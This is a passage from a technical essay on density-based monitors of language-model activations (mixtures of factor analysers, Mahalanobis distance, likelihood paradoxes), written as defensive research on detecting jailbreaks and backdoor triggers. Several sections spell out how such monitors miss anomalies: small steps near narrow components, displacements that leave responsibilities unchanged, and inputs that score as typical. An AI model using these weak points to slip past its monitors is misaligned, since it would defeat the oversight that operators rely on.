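where ‖x − μ‖ is the activation's distance from the mean and θ is the angle between its displacement and the subspace. Unfamiliar images did have larger angles, as the local view predicts. But they also lay closer to the mean, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Dividing the error by the length of the activation improved the separation, though it remained weak.

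Dividing by the spread in each direction, as Mahalanobis distance does, didn't work in those tests either. A detector based on it averaged an AUROC of 0.555 over four sets of unfamiliar images and scored below 0.43 on two of them. An unfamiliar input may produce a weak response in the network instead of a strange one, and a detector that looks for large distances will then tend to miss it.

For language models, the closest support comes from *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). The method measures how the activation at the last prompt token changes from one layer to the next. To compute its score, it divides each coordinate of that change by the coordinate's normal standard deviation, because the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions that vary little during clean processing. This agrees with the idea of quiet directions,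 but the method treats coordinates separately, so it would miss a displacement like B in the two-coordinate example.

### What the latent dimension decides

The latent dimension is a property of a component, not of a single input, so a monitor cannot measure it for a new activation and raise an alarm when it is too high. It affects the alarm indirectly, by determining which displacements count as normal.

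Suppose the component in the 100-dimensional example gains a third factor, of variance 1, in the direction of the step out of the subspace. The variance in that direction rises from 0.01 to 1.01, so the same step adds 0.99 to D² instead of 100, even though the activation is unchanged. That is a fourteenth of the standard deviation of D², so the detector will almost certainly fail to flag the activation.

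The third factor is correct and prevents false alarms if ordinary activations vary along that direction, but it is harmful if it comes from attacks in the training data. Suppose 5% of the component's training activations are attacks, each displaced by that one unit. The variance in that direction is then about 0.058, and the mean shifts slightly towards the attacks. If the factor fits this variance, the displacement of a later attack of the same kind adds about 16 to D², so most such attacks would stay below the threshold.

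An extra factor that fits only chance patterns does less damage. With 1,000 training points in 100 dimensions, the largest variance that noise alone produces in any direction is about 1.7 times the true noise variance, so a step along that direction would still add about 58.

Too few factors cause the opposite problem. Suppose ordinary activations vary along three directions, with variances of 9, 9 and 1, but the component has only two factors. If the fit spreads the leftover variance evenly over the other 98 directions, the noise variance doubles to about 0.02. D² still averages 100, but its standard deviation rises from 14 to about 71, because ordinary variation along the third direction now counts as a large residual. At the old threshold of 124, the detector would flag about 22% of normal inputs instead of 5%.

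The engineer could restore the 5% rate by raising the threshold to about 242. But a unit step in a truly quiet direction now adds only about 50, and the detector would catch roughly 9% of such steps, down from more than 99.9%. So a single missing factor can make the detector nearly useless for small anomalies, even after calibration on normal data.

If every component has the same number of latent dimensions, some regions may lack a factor they need, while others may have a spare one that could fit a few attacks in the training data.

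### Why the subspaces should be local

Activations may vary little along a direction in one region but a lot along it in another. Fitting a single subspace to all activations would then leave fewer directions with little variation, or none, although it would be simpler and could draw on far more data.

Suppose a mixture has 50 components in the same 100-dimensional space, all equally common and with the same mean. Each has two factors of variance 9, and no two components share a direction, so together the factors cover all 100 dimensions. Each component still has 98 quiet directions, with variance 0.01. But a single covariance matrix fitted to all the data has variance 9/50 + 0.01 = 0.19 in every direction. Under this global model, a unit step in any direction adds about 5 to D², while the standard deviation of D² for ordinary activations is about 95. Under the correct local component, a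 unit step in a quiet direction adds 100, and the standard deviation is about 14.

After the step, the activation would usually still be far from the other components. Suppose an activation from component 1 moves one unit along a factor of component 7. That movement is normal for component 7, but component 7 has no factors along the directions in which component 1 varies. The activation's ordinary variation in those directions adds about 1,800, on average, to its squared distance from component 7.

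Real activations will rarely be this tidy. Regions can share directions, and they usually have different means. Ndiour and colleagues trained a network to recognise four handwritten digits and limited its last hidden layer to three dimensions so that they could plot the activations. The classes differed in shape, and one spread mainly along a single axis. They argue that fitting a separate subspace to each class can model such data much better, although a single global subspace is attractive when there are few samples per class. For language models, Chen and colleagues likewise argue that the relevant low-dimensional subspace varies between neighbourhoods, and one of their scores is the residual outside a subspace learned for each cluster.

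### Why responsibilities are not an alarm

Responsibilities always sum to 1, so a confident assignment does not mean that the input is familiar. The formula shows exactly what they leave out. For components with the same covariance matrix Σ, Kamoi and Kobayashi write the probability of each class, which corresponds to a responsibility, as

Rₖ(x) = exp(μₖᵀΣ⁻¹x + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼᵀΣ⁻¹x + cⱼ),

where cₖ is a constant that depends on the component's mean and weight. Each component's D² also contains the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which grows with the square of the activation's size. Because it is the same for every component, it cancels.

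Something similar happens when the components have different subspaces but share one noise matrix, as in the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues. With 100 components of ten factors each, the loadings span at most 1,000 directions, and the differences between the means span at most 99 more. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that leaves at least 2,997 directions perpendicular to all of these when distances are measured in units of the noise. If an activation moves in one of the remaining directions, every component's D² rises by the same amount, so the responsibilities stay the same however far it moves.

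An even split of responsibility between two components would be a poor alarm, because ordinary activations in the overlap between their regions also produce even splits. Responsibilities are still useful for choosing which component's residual the monitor should examine, and for showing an analyst which region an alarm came from. Scores are also hard to compare between activations from different components, because each component's density also depends on its volume.

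### The regions in two language models

Shafran and colleagues trained the largest published mixtures of this kind for language models. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components at layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, 12 in all. They used 100 million activations on The Pile, a large public collection of text, to train each mixture. Every component had ten factors, which they describe as a conservative approximation to the number of directions in which activations vary locally.

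To identify what each sampled component represents, a language model labelled the pattern in passages to which that component assigned high likelihood. Some components covered narrow regions, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, where directions within the region separated sports leagues from government commissions and historic registers. Others covered broad regions, such as one for film and television genres, where one direction led towards fantasy and another towards detective stories. In general, variation was more often about meaning in broad regions and about grammar or form in narrow ones.

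As the number of components grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 components. This would affect how an engineer interprets an alarm, because a large residual might mean that a familiar word has appeared in an unfamiliar context if the region is narrow, or that there is unusual content on a familiar topic if the region is broad.

A topic can also span several components. Of 670 components checked from the mixtures of 8,000, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared one with all three. An activation may therefore move to a neighbouring component and stay on the same topic, so a change of component is not by itself suspicious.

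Localisation tests were also used to check whether the regions and directions have a role in the model's computation. In these tests, a method has to find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. The experimenter then alters that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. The mixtures tested were smaller, with 25 to 250 components, and were trained on the benchmark's own data. On questions about an entity's continent, country or language, they reached 60% to 86% accuracy and outperformed sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons. On a multiple-choice task, where the information was the position of the correct answer, they reached 80% for Gemma and 71% for Llama, compared with about 92% for the best supervised method.

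On the questions about entities, a single factor analyser did as well as the mixture, and the component means alone were enough in Gemma. On the multiple-choice task, a single factor analyser reached only 35% in each model, and the means alone reached 39% in Gemma. So only some of the information depends on having many regions, each with its own directions. This is evidence of local structure in language models, but it concerns information that the experimenters were already looking for. An unfamiliar input might not disturb the same structure.

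Steering tests measure whether changing an activation changes the model's output in the intended way. The team moved activations partway towards a component's mean and had a language model judge whether the text became relevant to that component's theme and stayed fluent. Compared with steering by sparse autoencoder features, this roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

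A later benchmark, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It scored steering from 0 to 2 on a combination of criteria, including how much of a concept's variety the outputs covered. On Gemma-3-1B, a mixture of factor analysers scored 1.40, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.99, and a single factor analyser scored 1.58. The single analyser had the advantage of being fitted to examples of the concept, while the mixture was trained on general text. For days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, the mixture scored 0.32 and the sparse autoencoder scored 1.40. The benchmark used only the component that best matched each concept, which may work badly if a concept is spread across several components.

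### Poor reconstruction as a possible signal

Shafran and colleagues list the result closest to detection among their limitations. When a new activation lies in a region that was rare or absent in the training data, the mixture may assign it to the nearest component even if none fits well, and the reconstruction error is then high. Adding components can improve coverage of the training data but does not guarantee a low error elsewhere.

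A high error on unfamiliar inputs is a defect for researchers who want to break every activation into understandable parts, but it is what the designer of a monitor wants. However, the team did not test detection or compare errors on ordinary prompts with errors on jailbreaks, backdoor triggers or any other anomalies. Ordinary activations also leave residuals, whose size depends partly on the number of components, so only an unusually large residual could count as a warning.

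Their measure of error would also need to change, because it averages the squared error equally over all coordinates, so ordinary variation in a noisy coordinate could hide a step in a quiet one. The residual term of D² avoids this.

The published mixtures would probably make poor monitors for a chat assistant, even with the better score. They were fitted to activations from two base models, which have no assistant training, as they processed documents from The Pile. Conversations with an assistant have a different format and often a different style, so even ordinary ones might leave large residuals. An engineer would need to fit a new mixture to activations from the assistant's own normal traffic before testing whether attacks leave larger residuals.

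## The case that likelihood can mistake the unfamiliar for the normal

The case for a local score depends on the fitted density being low on unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, two groups of researchers found image models that assigned high density to such inputs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, a neural network that turns images into Gaussian noise by reversible steps, so it can calculate the exact density of any image. They also scored photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the density of a typical house number was about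 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of image model. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods of all. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should.

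Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently reported the same result in *WAIC, but Why?*. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) later tested a flow trained on CIFAR-10 in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.063 at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, which means the flow gave a house number a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image about 94% of the time. Yet such models never generate images that resemble house numbers.

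Part of the explanation applies directly to Gaussians. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so that one dataset "sits inside of" the other. They used an approximation to show why this raises the likelihood, and for a Gaussian the approximation is exact. If unfamiliar inputs have the same mean as the normal ones but covariance Σ′ instead of Σ, their average log-density is higher by

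½ (d − tr(Σ⁻¹Σ′)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose unfamiliar activations in 4,096 dimensions have 20% less variance than normal in every direction. Their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 3,277 instead of 4,096, which is nine standard deviations too low. A detector that flags only large distances would rate them as the most normal inputs it had ever scored. Something like this happened in the image classifier that Guan and colleagues studied, where unfamiliar images lay closer to the mean than familiar ones.

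### Density is not probability mass

A density can be highest where samples almost never fall, because the probability of landing in a region depends on its volume as well as its density. Choi and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 784 dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about √784 = 28 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of e³⁹². Samples almost never fall near the centre because the ball of radius 14 around it has only 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the volume of the ball of radius 28, which outweighs the higher density.

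*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* explains the one-way pattern in terms of entropy, which for a continuous distribution is minus the average log-density of its own samples. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) starts from the observation that the misjudged images tend to be simpler than the training set. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q that of unfamiliar ones. If the model fits P perfectly, the average log-density of normal inputs exceeds that of unfamiliar ones by

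KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is the entropy and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P and is never negative. The gap turns negative when normal inputs have so much more entropy than unfamiliar ones that the difference exceeds the divergence. Highly varied normal data therefore make the problem more likely, and a safety monitor's normal data ought to be highly varied.

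The number of dimensions also matters. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) prove that an unfavourable entropy gap can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions under certain independence assumptions. They tested the prediction by reducing images to fewer independent components. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the normal data and images of house numbers as the anomalies, AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still worse than guessing. With the roles reversed, the reduction lowered AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862.

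### Why a perfect density does not settle what is anomalous

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the more basic objection that an input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it, even when two descriptions contain the same information. Suppose a quantity r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. All its values have density 1, so none looks anomalous. If an engineer records r² instead, the density becomes 1/(2r), which is 5 for r = 0.1 and 0.56 for r = 0.9, so large values now look unusual even though the inputs have not changed.

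In general, if a reversible function f changes the coordinates, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any scoring rule, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, there is even a change that swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution as it was.

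They also construct an example without changing the coordinates. Nearly all of an image's pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values with sides of 10 units. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and these fall in a cube with sides of one unit. The black cube has a thousand times the volume and a thousand times the pixels, so both colours have the same density. A perfect model would treat the white pixels, which stand out to any viewer, as no more anomalous than the black ones. But it would flag one dark grey, almost indistinguishable from black, that occurs once in 10,000 pixels.

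A linear change of coordinates multiplies every density by the same factor, so it doesn't change how inputs rank. But the layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so the densities at layer 8 and layer 22 may rank the same inputs differently even if both mixtures fit perfectly, and there is no mathematical reason to call either ranking correct. Density may still work at any particular layer, but the choice of layer is an assumption about what counts as unusual.

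Le Lan and Dinh suggest making such assumptions explicit by dividing the density of normal inputs by that of a chosen background distribution. The ratio is the same in all coordinates because the determinant cancels. Using a plain density score is equivalent to choosing a uniform background. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that if anomalies are spread uniformly over the space, ranking by the density of normal data achieves the best possible AUROC. Attacks on a language model seem unlikely to be spread uniformly, since the same network computes their activations and those of ordinary requests. For a mixture fitted to an assistant's traffic, a second mixture fitted to general text might be a better background, although attacks need not resemble general text either.

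### A thin component with a high peak

Kamkari and colleagues connect the paradox to local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary around a point. They illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussians placed far apart in three dimensions. The main component has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, so its local dimension is 2. The other component, which has a small weight δ, has standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two, so its local dimension is 1.

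Take σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The density of a component at its own centre is its weight divided by (2π)³ᐟ² times the product of its standard deviations. The main component gets

0.99 / (15.75 × 1 × 1 × 0.001) ≈ 63,

and the thin one gets

0.01 / (15.75 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 635.

The density is about ten times higher at the centre of the thin component than at the centre of the broad one, although the thin component produces only one sample in a hundred. In general, the thin component has the higher peak whenever its width ε is smaller than about σδ, where σ is the width of the broad component and δ is the weight of the thin one. This can happen however small the weight is, if the component is thin enough.

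Dividing each component's probability by its peak density roughly measures the volume it fills. That volume is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)ᴸ, where L is the local dimension. With these numbers, each extra dimension multiplies the volume by 1,000. This would explain why only simpler images are mistaken for normal ones. A model can give them a very high density and still almost never generate them, because they fill so little volume. If it gave an equally high density to images that vary in more directions than its training data, it would have to generate them often.

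### When components have different latent dimensions

The thin component in that example represents anomalies, but thin components in a mixture of factor analysers may represent normal inputs. Letting each component have its own latent dimension creates a different problem because it affects how scores compare between regions.

Return to the space of 100 dimensions with noise variance 0.01, and suppose the mixture has two equally common components. The narrow one, which might describe stock greetings, has two factors of variance 9. The broad one, perhaps for open-ended questions, has 20 such factors. Ordinary activations have a D² of about 100 in either component, so they fit their own components equally well. But the log-density also contains −½ ln det C, and every factor raises the variance in one direction from 0.01 to 9.01. The 18 extra factors lower the log-density by

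18 × ½ ln(9.01/0.01) ≈ 61 nats,

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Leaving out the equal weights, ordinary activations score about 82 in the narrow component and 20 in the broad one.

If an anomaly moves one unit out of the narrow component's subspace, its D² rises by 100, which lowers its score by 50 nats, to about 32. It still scores higher than roughly 79% of the normal activations in the broad component.

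To flag 5% of all normal activations, the engineer has to set the threshold at a log-density of about 11. Every false alarm then comes from the broad component, which has 10% of its activations flagged. An activation near the narrow component is flagged only if its D² exceeds 241, so the detector catches about 5% of the one-unit steps. With a single component of the same shape and a D² threshold of 124, it caught more than 99.9%.

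Component weights do little to correct this. Each extra factor lowers the log-likelihood by 3.4 nats, whereas having a tenth of the weight lowers it by only 2.3. Giving the components equal latent dimensions would not remove the problem either. If two components have ten factors each but one has 100 times the variance along every factor, the ordinary activations of the higher-variance component still score about 23 nats lower.

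Giving each component its own noise matrix can have a much larger effect. In 4,096 dimensions, doubling the noise variance of every coordinate in one component lowers that component's typical score by about 1,420 nats.

### A threshold for each component

The simplest remedy is to compare an activation only with others from the same region. The monitor finds the component with the highest responsibility, computes D² under that component, and finds the share of held-out normal activations from that component with a larger D². This share is a tail probability, and the monitor raises an alarm when it is below, say, 5%. The determinant doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every activation in the component. In the example, both components would have a D² threshold of about 124 and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the detector would again catch more than 99.9% of the one-unit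 steps.

This needs enough normal data in each component to estimate a tail. If a component has 20 held-out activations, its 5% threshold depends on just one of them. A mixture of 32,000 components would need 32 million held-out activations to give each component 1,000 on average, and rare components would get far fewer. The theoretical distribution of D² could set the threshold where data is too scarce, provided that activations within a component are Gaussian.

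Setting a separate threshold for each component also has a drawback. At equal false-positive rates, the broad component accepts a region with e⁶¹ times the volume of the narrow component's. If anomalies were scattered uniformly, nearly all the undetected ones would fall in the broad region, and a single density threshold would do better because it accepts the least total volume for a given false-positive rate. Separate thresholds do better when anomalies are small departures from some ordinary kind of input. A jailbreak that wraps a common request in strange phrasing seems closer to this case, though that is a guess about where its activation falls.

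*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) develops a related idea for probabilistic circuits, which build a complicated density from sums and products of simpler ones. Its method keeps the likelihood responses of the individual parts instead of reducing them to one number. However, the method scores whole batches of inputs, and a monitor usually has to score one exchange at a time.

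### Testing for typical scores

If samples cluster at a certain likelihood, an unusually high likelihood is as suspicious as a low one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

|(1/M) Σₘ (−ln p(xₘ)) − H|

and flags the batch if the result is too large. H is the model's entropy, which they estimate by averaging −ln p over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out normal data.

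With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two images of house numbers and 100% of batches of ten, with about 1% false positives. With Glow trained on clothing, it flagged only 14% of batches of two handwritten digits, but all batches of ten. In some cases the test failed at every batch size tried. For one type of model trained on clothing, images of letters had almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches even with 25 images in each. A monitor that scores one activation per exchange has a batch size of one. Combining the tokens of a response would make the batch larger, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller than these figures suggest.

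A mixture with unequal components can cause further errors in the test. In the 100-dimensional example, normal scores cluster around 82 and 20, so their average is 51. The anomaly near the narrow component scores about 32. This is closer to the average than most normal scores are, so the test would rate the anomaly as more typical than most normal activations.

Applying the test within each component avoids this, since the monitor then flags any D² that is unusually low or high for that component. This two-sided test would easily catch the activations with 20% less variance in 4,096 dimensions, but it would often miss the same reduction in 100 dimensions, where D² falls by only 1.4 standard deviations.

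Le Lan and Dinh point out that typicality depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does, and that in coordinates where the normal data are uniform, the typicality test accepts everything. Kim and colleagues found that plain likelihood outperformed the typicality test across 47 tabular datasets.

Choi and colleagues tried a different remedy, training five models and scoring each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the log-likelihood across models. This penalises images on which the models disagree. The score did much better than a simple typicality measure based on distance from the expected sphere. They found this puzzling, because in a test with fitted Gaussians the score was still highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the performance.

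### Likelihood and local dimension together

Kamkari and colleagues propose a test with two thresholds:

1. If the log-likelihood is low, flag the input.
2. If the log-likelihood is high but the local dimension is low, flag the input as well, because the high density probably covers very little volume.
3. If both are high, accept the input.

They estimate the local dimension from the trained model. For a flow, they take the matrix of derivatives that converts small changes in the noise into changes in the image, and count the directions in which it stretches by more than a cut-off. They choose the cut-off by comparison with a simpler estimate, based on neighbouring points in the training data. They also applied the test to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise gradually. These are the AUROC figures:

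| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion model, likelihood only | Diffusion model, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Clothing | Characters from many alphabets | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
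| Digits | Clothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Digits | Characters from many alphabets | 0.796 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on the difficult pairs is large, but the figures somewhat overstate it. Because the method has two thresholds, many combinations of settings give the same false-positive rate, and the AUROC is calculated from the best detection rate among them. An engineer with only normal examples would not know which combination gives that rate. The method also cannot score below likelihood alone on this measure, because setting the dimension threshold to its minimum turns off the second step.

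Matching plain likelihood on the easy pairs is still an achievement, because some rival methods do not. One that corrects the likelihood for how well an image compresses raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers to 0.835, but lowered it from 0.987 to 0.771 with the roles reversed. A likelihood ratio with a background model did worse, at 0.299 and 0.302. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in several other remedies, argues that a new score should at least match plain likelihood everywhere, and treats the ultimate cause of the paradox as unresolved.

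The test does not transfer well to a mixture of factor analysers, where the local dimension is essentially the number of factors in the nearest component. In the 100-dimensional example, a dimension threshold above 2 would flag all the normal inputs in the narrow component, and a lower one would have no effect, so neither would separate the one-unit anomaly from the normal inputs near it.

But finding how much probability a region has doesn't require local dimension, because each component's weight is a parameter of the mixture. In the three-dimensional example, the engineer could see that the thin component has a weight of 1% and decide to flag every input assigned to it. If those inputs turned out to be normal, this would add one percentage point to the false-positive rate.

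### What carries over from image models

The most alarming result, a huge density in a region with no training data, should not occur in a well-fitted Gaussian mixture. Let h be the highest peak density of any component and D²ₘᵢₙ the squared distance to the nearest one, measured in that component's own units. The density of the mixture can never exceed

h × exp(−½ D²ₘᵢₙ),

so it must become tiny far from every component. A flow has no such limit. Kamkari and colleagues cite evidence that flows for images respond strongly to fine local detail and to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unfamiliar photographs share with familiar ones.

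The limit helps only at a sufficient distance, because h may belong to a very narrow component. In the 100-dimensional example, the detector with the single density threshold misses about 95% of one-unit steps out of the narrow subspace but catches more than 99.9% of two-unit steps. Gaussian mixtures are therefore subject to a milder form of the paradox. They can miss small anomalies near narrow components and inputs too close to a component's mean, and their rankings still depend on the choice of layer.

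Likelihood also appears less prone to this mistake on learned representations than on pixels. Kim and colleagues tested flows on ten datasets of embeddings, vectors that a neural network had computed from images or text. They counted a failure as paradoxical only if most rival detectors did better by a clear margin, and found no such case. The flow was the best neural detector on nine of the ten datasets. They suggest that features are less strongly correlated in embeddings than in pixels, since the CIFAR-10 embeddings had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, compared with 11 for the original images.

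The flow avoided the paradox but still did not detect unusual text well. Its AUROC on the text embeddings ranged from 0.50 for film reviews to 0.76 for news articles. The other methods had similar trouble, so the anomalies may have been hard to detect in those embeddings.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends comparing complicated image models with a single full-covariance Gaussian, or with probabilistic PCA in fewer dimensions, to guard against poor generalisation. The same check would be worthwhile for a large mixture, because the extra components are useful only if the mixture's score does better than a single Gaussian's.

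## The case that a single Gaussian is enough

A single Gaussian has often matched more complicated density models on activations, and it is easier to fit than a mixture. Its mean and covariance are averages over the normal examples, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a number of components, a latent dimension or starting values. The covariance matrix is large, but every example helps to estimate all of it. A mixture of 1,000 components, fitted to the 206,000 safe examples that Chen and colleagues collected for each model, would have an average of 206 examples per component.

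A single Gaussian also has no narrow component whose high peak could hide nearby anomalies. Its ranking of inputs doesn't depend on the scale or orientation of the coordinates, because refitting the Gaussian after any invertible linear transformation gives every input the same D².

Some of the best results come from industrial inspection. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. For each of 15 categories of items, they fitted one Gaussian to the network's activations on flawless examples. Distance from that Gaussian detected defects with an average AUROC of 0.958, better than any earlier method on the benchmark. At the best layer of one network, it reached 0.967, compared with 0.851 when they ignored correlations between coordinates and 0.829 for plain distance from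 the mean. The low-variance directions were crucial, as supporters of a local score would expect, but one covariance matrix per category was enough to use them. However, images of one kind of object vary far less than an assistant's traffic.

Studies of text provide similar evidence. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to detect requests that a dialogue assistant was not built to handle. Mahalanobis distance did far better than Euclidean distance, and its variants differed little. One variant ignores the classes of normal requests and fits a single Gaussian to all of them. Its performance fell less than the standard variant's when training data were reduced.

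### Estimating one large covariance matrix

A covariance matrix has an inverse once there are more examples than dimensions, but the estimate can still be poor. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) fitted a Gaussian to points simulated from a known Gaussian, and found that new points from the same source lay further from the fitted model than the training points did. In theory, with n examples in d dimensions, the squared distance D² averages d for the training points but about d × n/(n − d) for new ones. With 5,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the averages are 2,000 and about 3,300.

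Setting the threshold on held-out examples corrects for this shift but does not restore the lost sensitivity. When Maciejewski and colleagues moved points eight units from the mean, a model fitted to 5,000 examples could not distinguish them from normal ones, while a model fitted to 50,000 separated them better. For points 32 units away, the estimation error no longer mattered.

This favours pooling the data. By the formula, D² for new points would be only 2% too high with 206,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, but 69% too high for a component with 10,000 activations and its own full covariance matrix. A mixture of factor analysers reduces this excess, but only by treating most of the variation in each component as independent noise.

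Regularisation makes the estimate more stable. The simplest method adds a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) uses 0.0001. Rippel and colleagues used shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance S with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ = (1 − ρ)S + ρ (tr S / d) I.

The principal directions stay the same, but every variance moves towards the average variance, tr S / d. This counteracts the usual sampling error, which makes the largest variances too large and the smallest too small. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses a formula to choose the ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses this method in a language-model monitor to combine the anomaly scores from all layers into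 one.

Shrinkage doesn't always reduce sensitivity much. For example, the earlier component in 100 dimensions has a variance of 9.01 in two directions and 0.01 in the other 98. The average variance is 0.19, so shrinkage with ρ = 0.1 raises the smaller variances to 0.028. A one-unit step in a low-variance direction then adds 36 to D² instead of 100. But the standard deviation of D² for ordinary activations also falls, from 14 to 5.5, so the step still raises D² by 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 7 without shrinkage.

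Shrinkage reduces sensitivity much more in a direction with far lower variance than the others. If a direction had a variance of 0.0001, shrinkage would raise it to about 0.019. A step of 0.1 in that direction, which is ten of its original standard deviations, would then add only 0.5 to D² instead of 100.

### Subtracting a background

Directions that carry no information about an anomaly still add random variation to D², which can hide the directions that do. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their normal data came in labelled classes. They gave each class its own mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and also fitted a single background Gaussian to all the data together. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

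RMD(x) = minₖ D²ₖ(x) − D²₀(x),

where D²ₖ is the squared distance to class k and D²₀ the squared distance to the background. Apart from constants, this is a likelihood ratio, like the one that Le Lan and Dinh suggest. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel.

Ren and colleagues tested background subtraction on an image classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The remaining directions together contributed a lot to the scores, but about the same amount for both sets. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. But in Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests with house numbers, the low-variance directions were the most useful. Perhaps photographs of similar objects differ from the normal data mainly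 along directions that already distinguish the normal classes, while very different images also differ along the low-variance directions.

The correction helped less when the network had been fine-tuned for the task. On activations from BERT, an early language model, it raised the AUROC for detecting requests outside an assistant's scope from 0.755 to 0.920 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. The correction still helped detect DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria after fine-tuning, raising the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720.

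Replacing the Gaussians with normalising flows did not help in the CIFAR test. The flows scored 0.761 alone and 0.783 with a background flow subtracted, while the relative Gaussian score reached 0.810. But the Gaussian score uses 100 class means, so this result is evidence for a simple covariance, not for a single centre.

### Rejecting strange or harmful requests

If the normal data form one undivided class, the class and the background are the same Gaussian, and the relative distance is always zero. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) needed a different background for the detector they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used a second Gaussian with the same mean and variances but no correlations:

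score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σdiag⁻¹ (x − μ).

This isolates unusual combinations of coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, where both variances are 5, activations A and B each have a diagonal distance of 18/5 = 3.6. A scores 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 and B scores 18 − 3.6 = 14.4, so B stands out more clearly than before. However, the score can miss activations far out along the ellipse. An activation at (19, 29) has the same D² as B but a diagonal distance of 32.4, so its score is −14.4 and the detector would rate it as far more normal than A.

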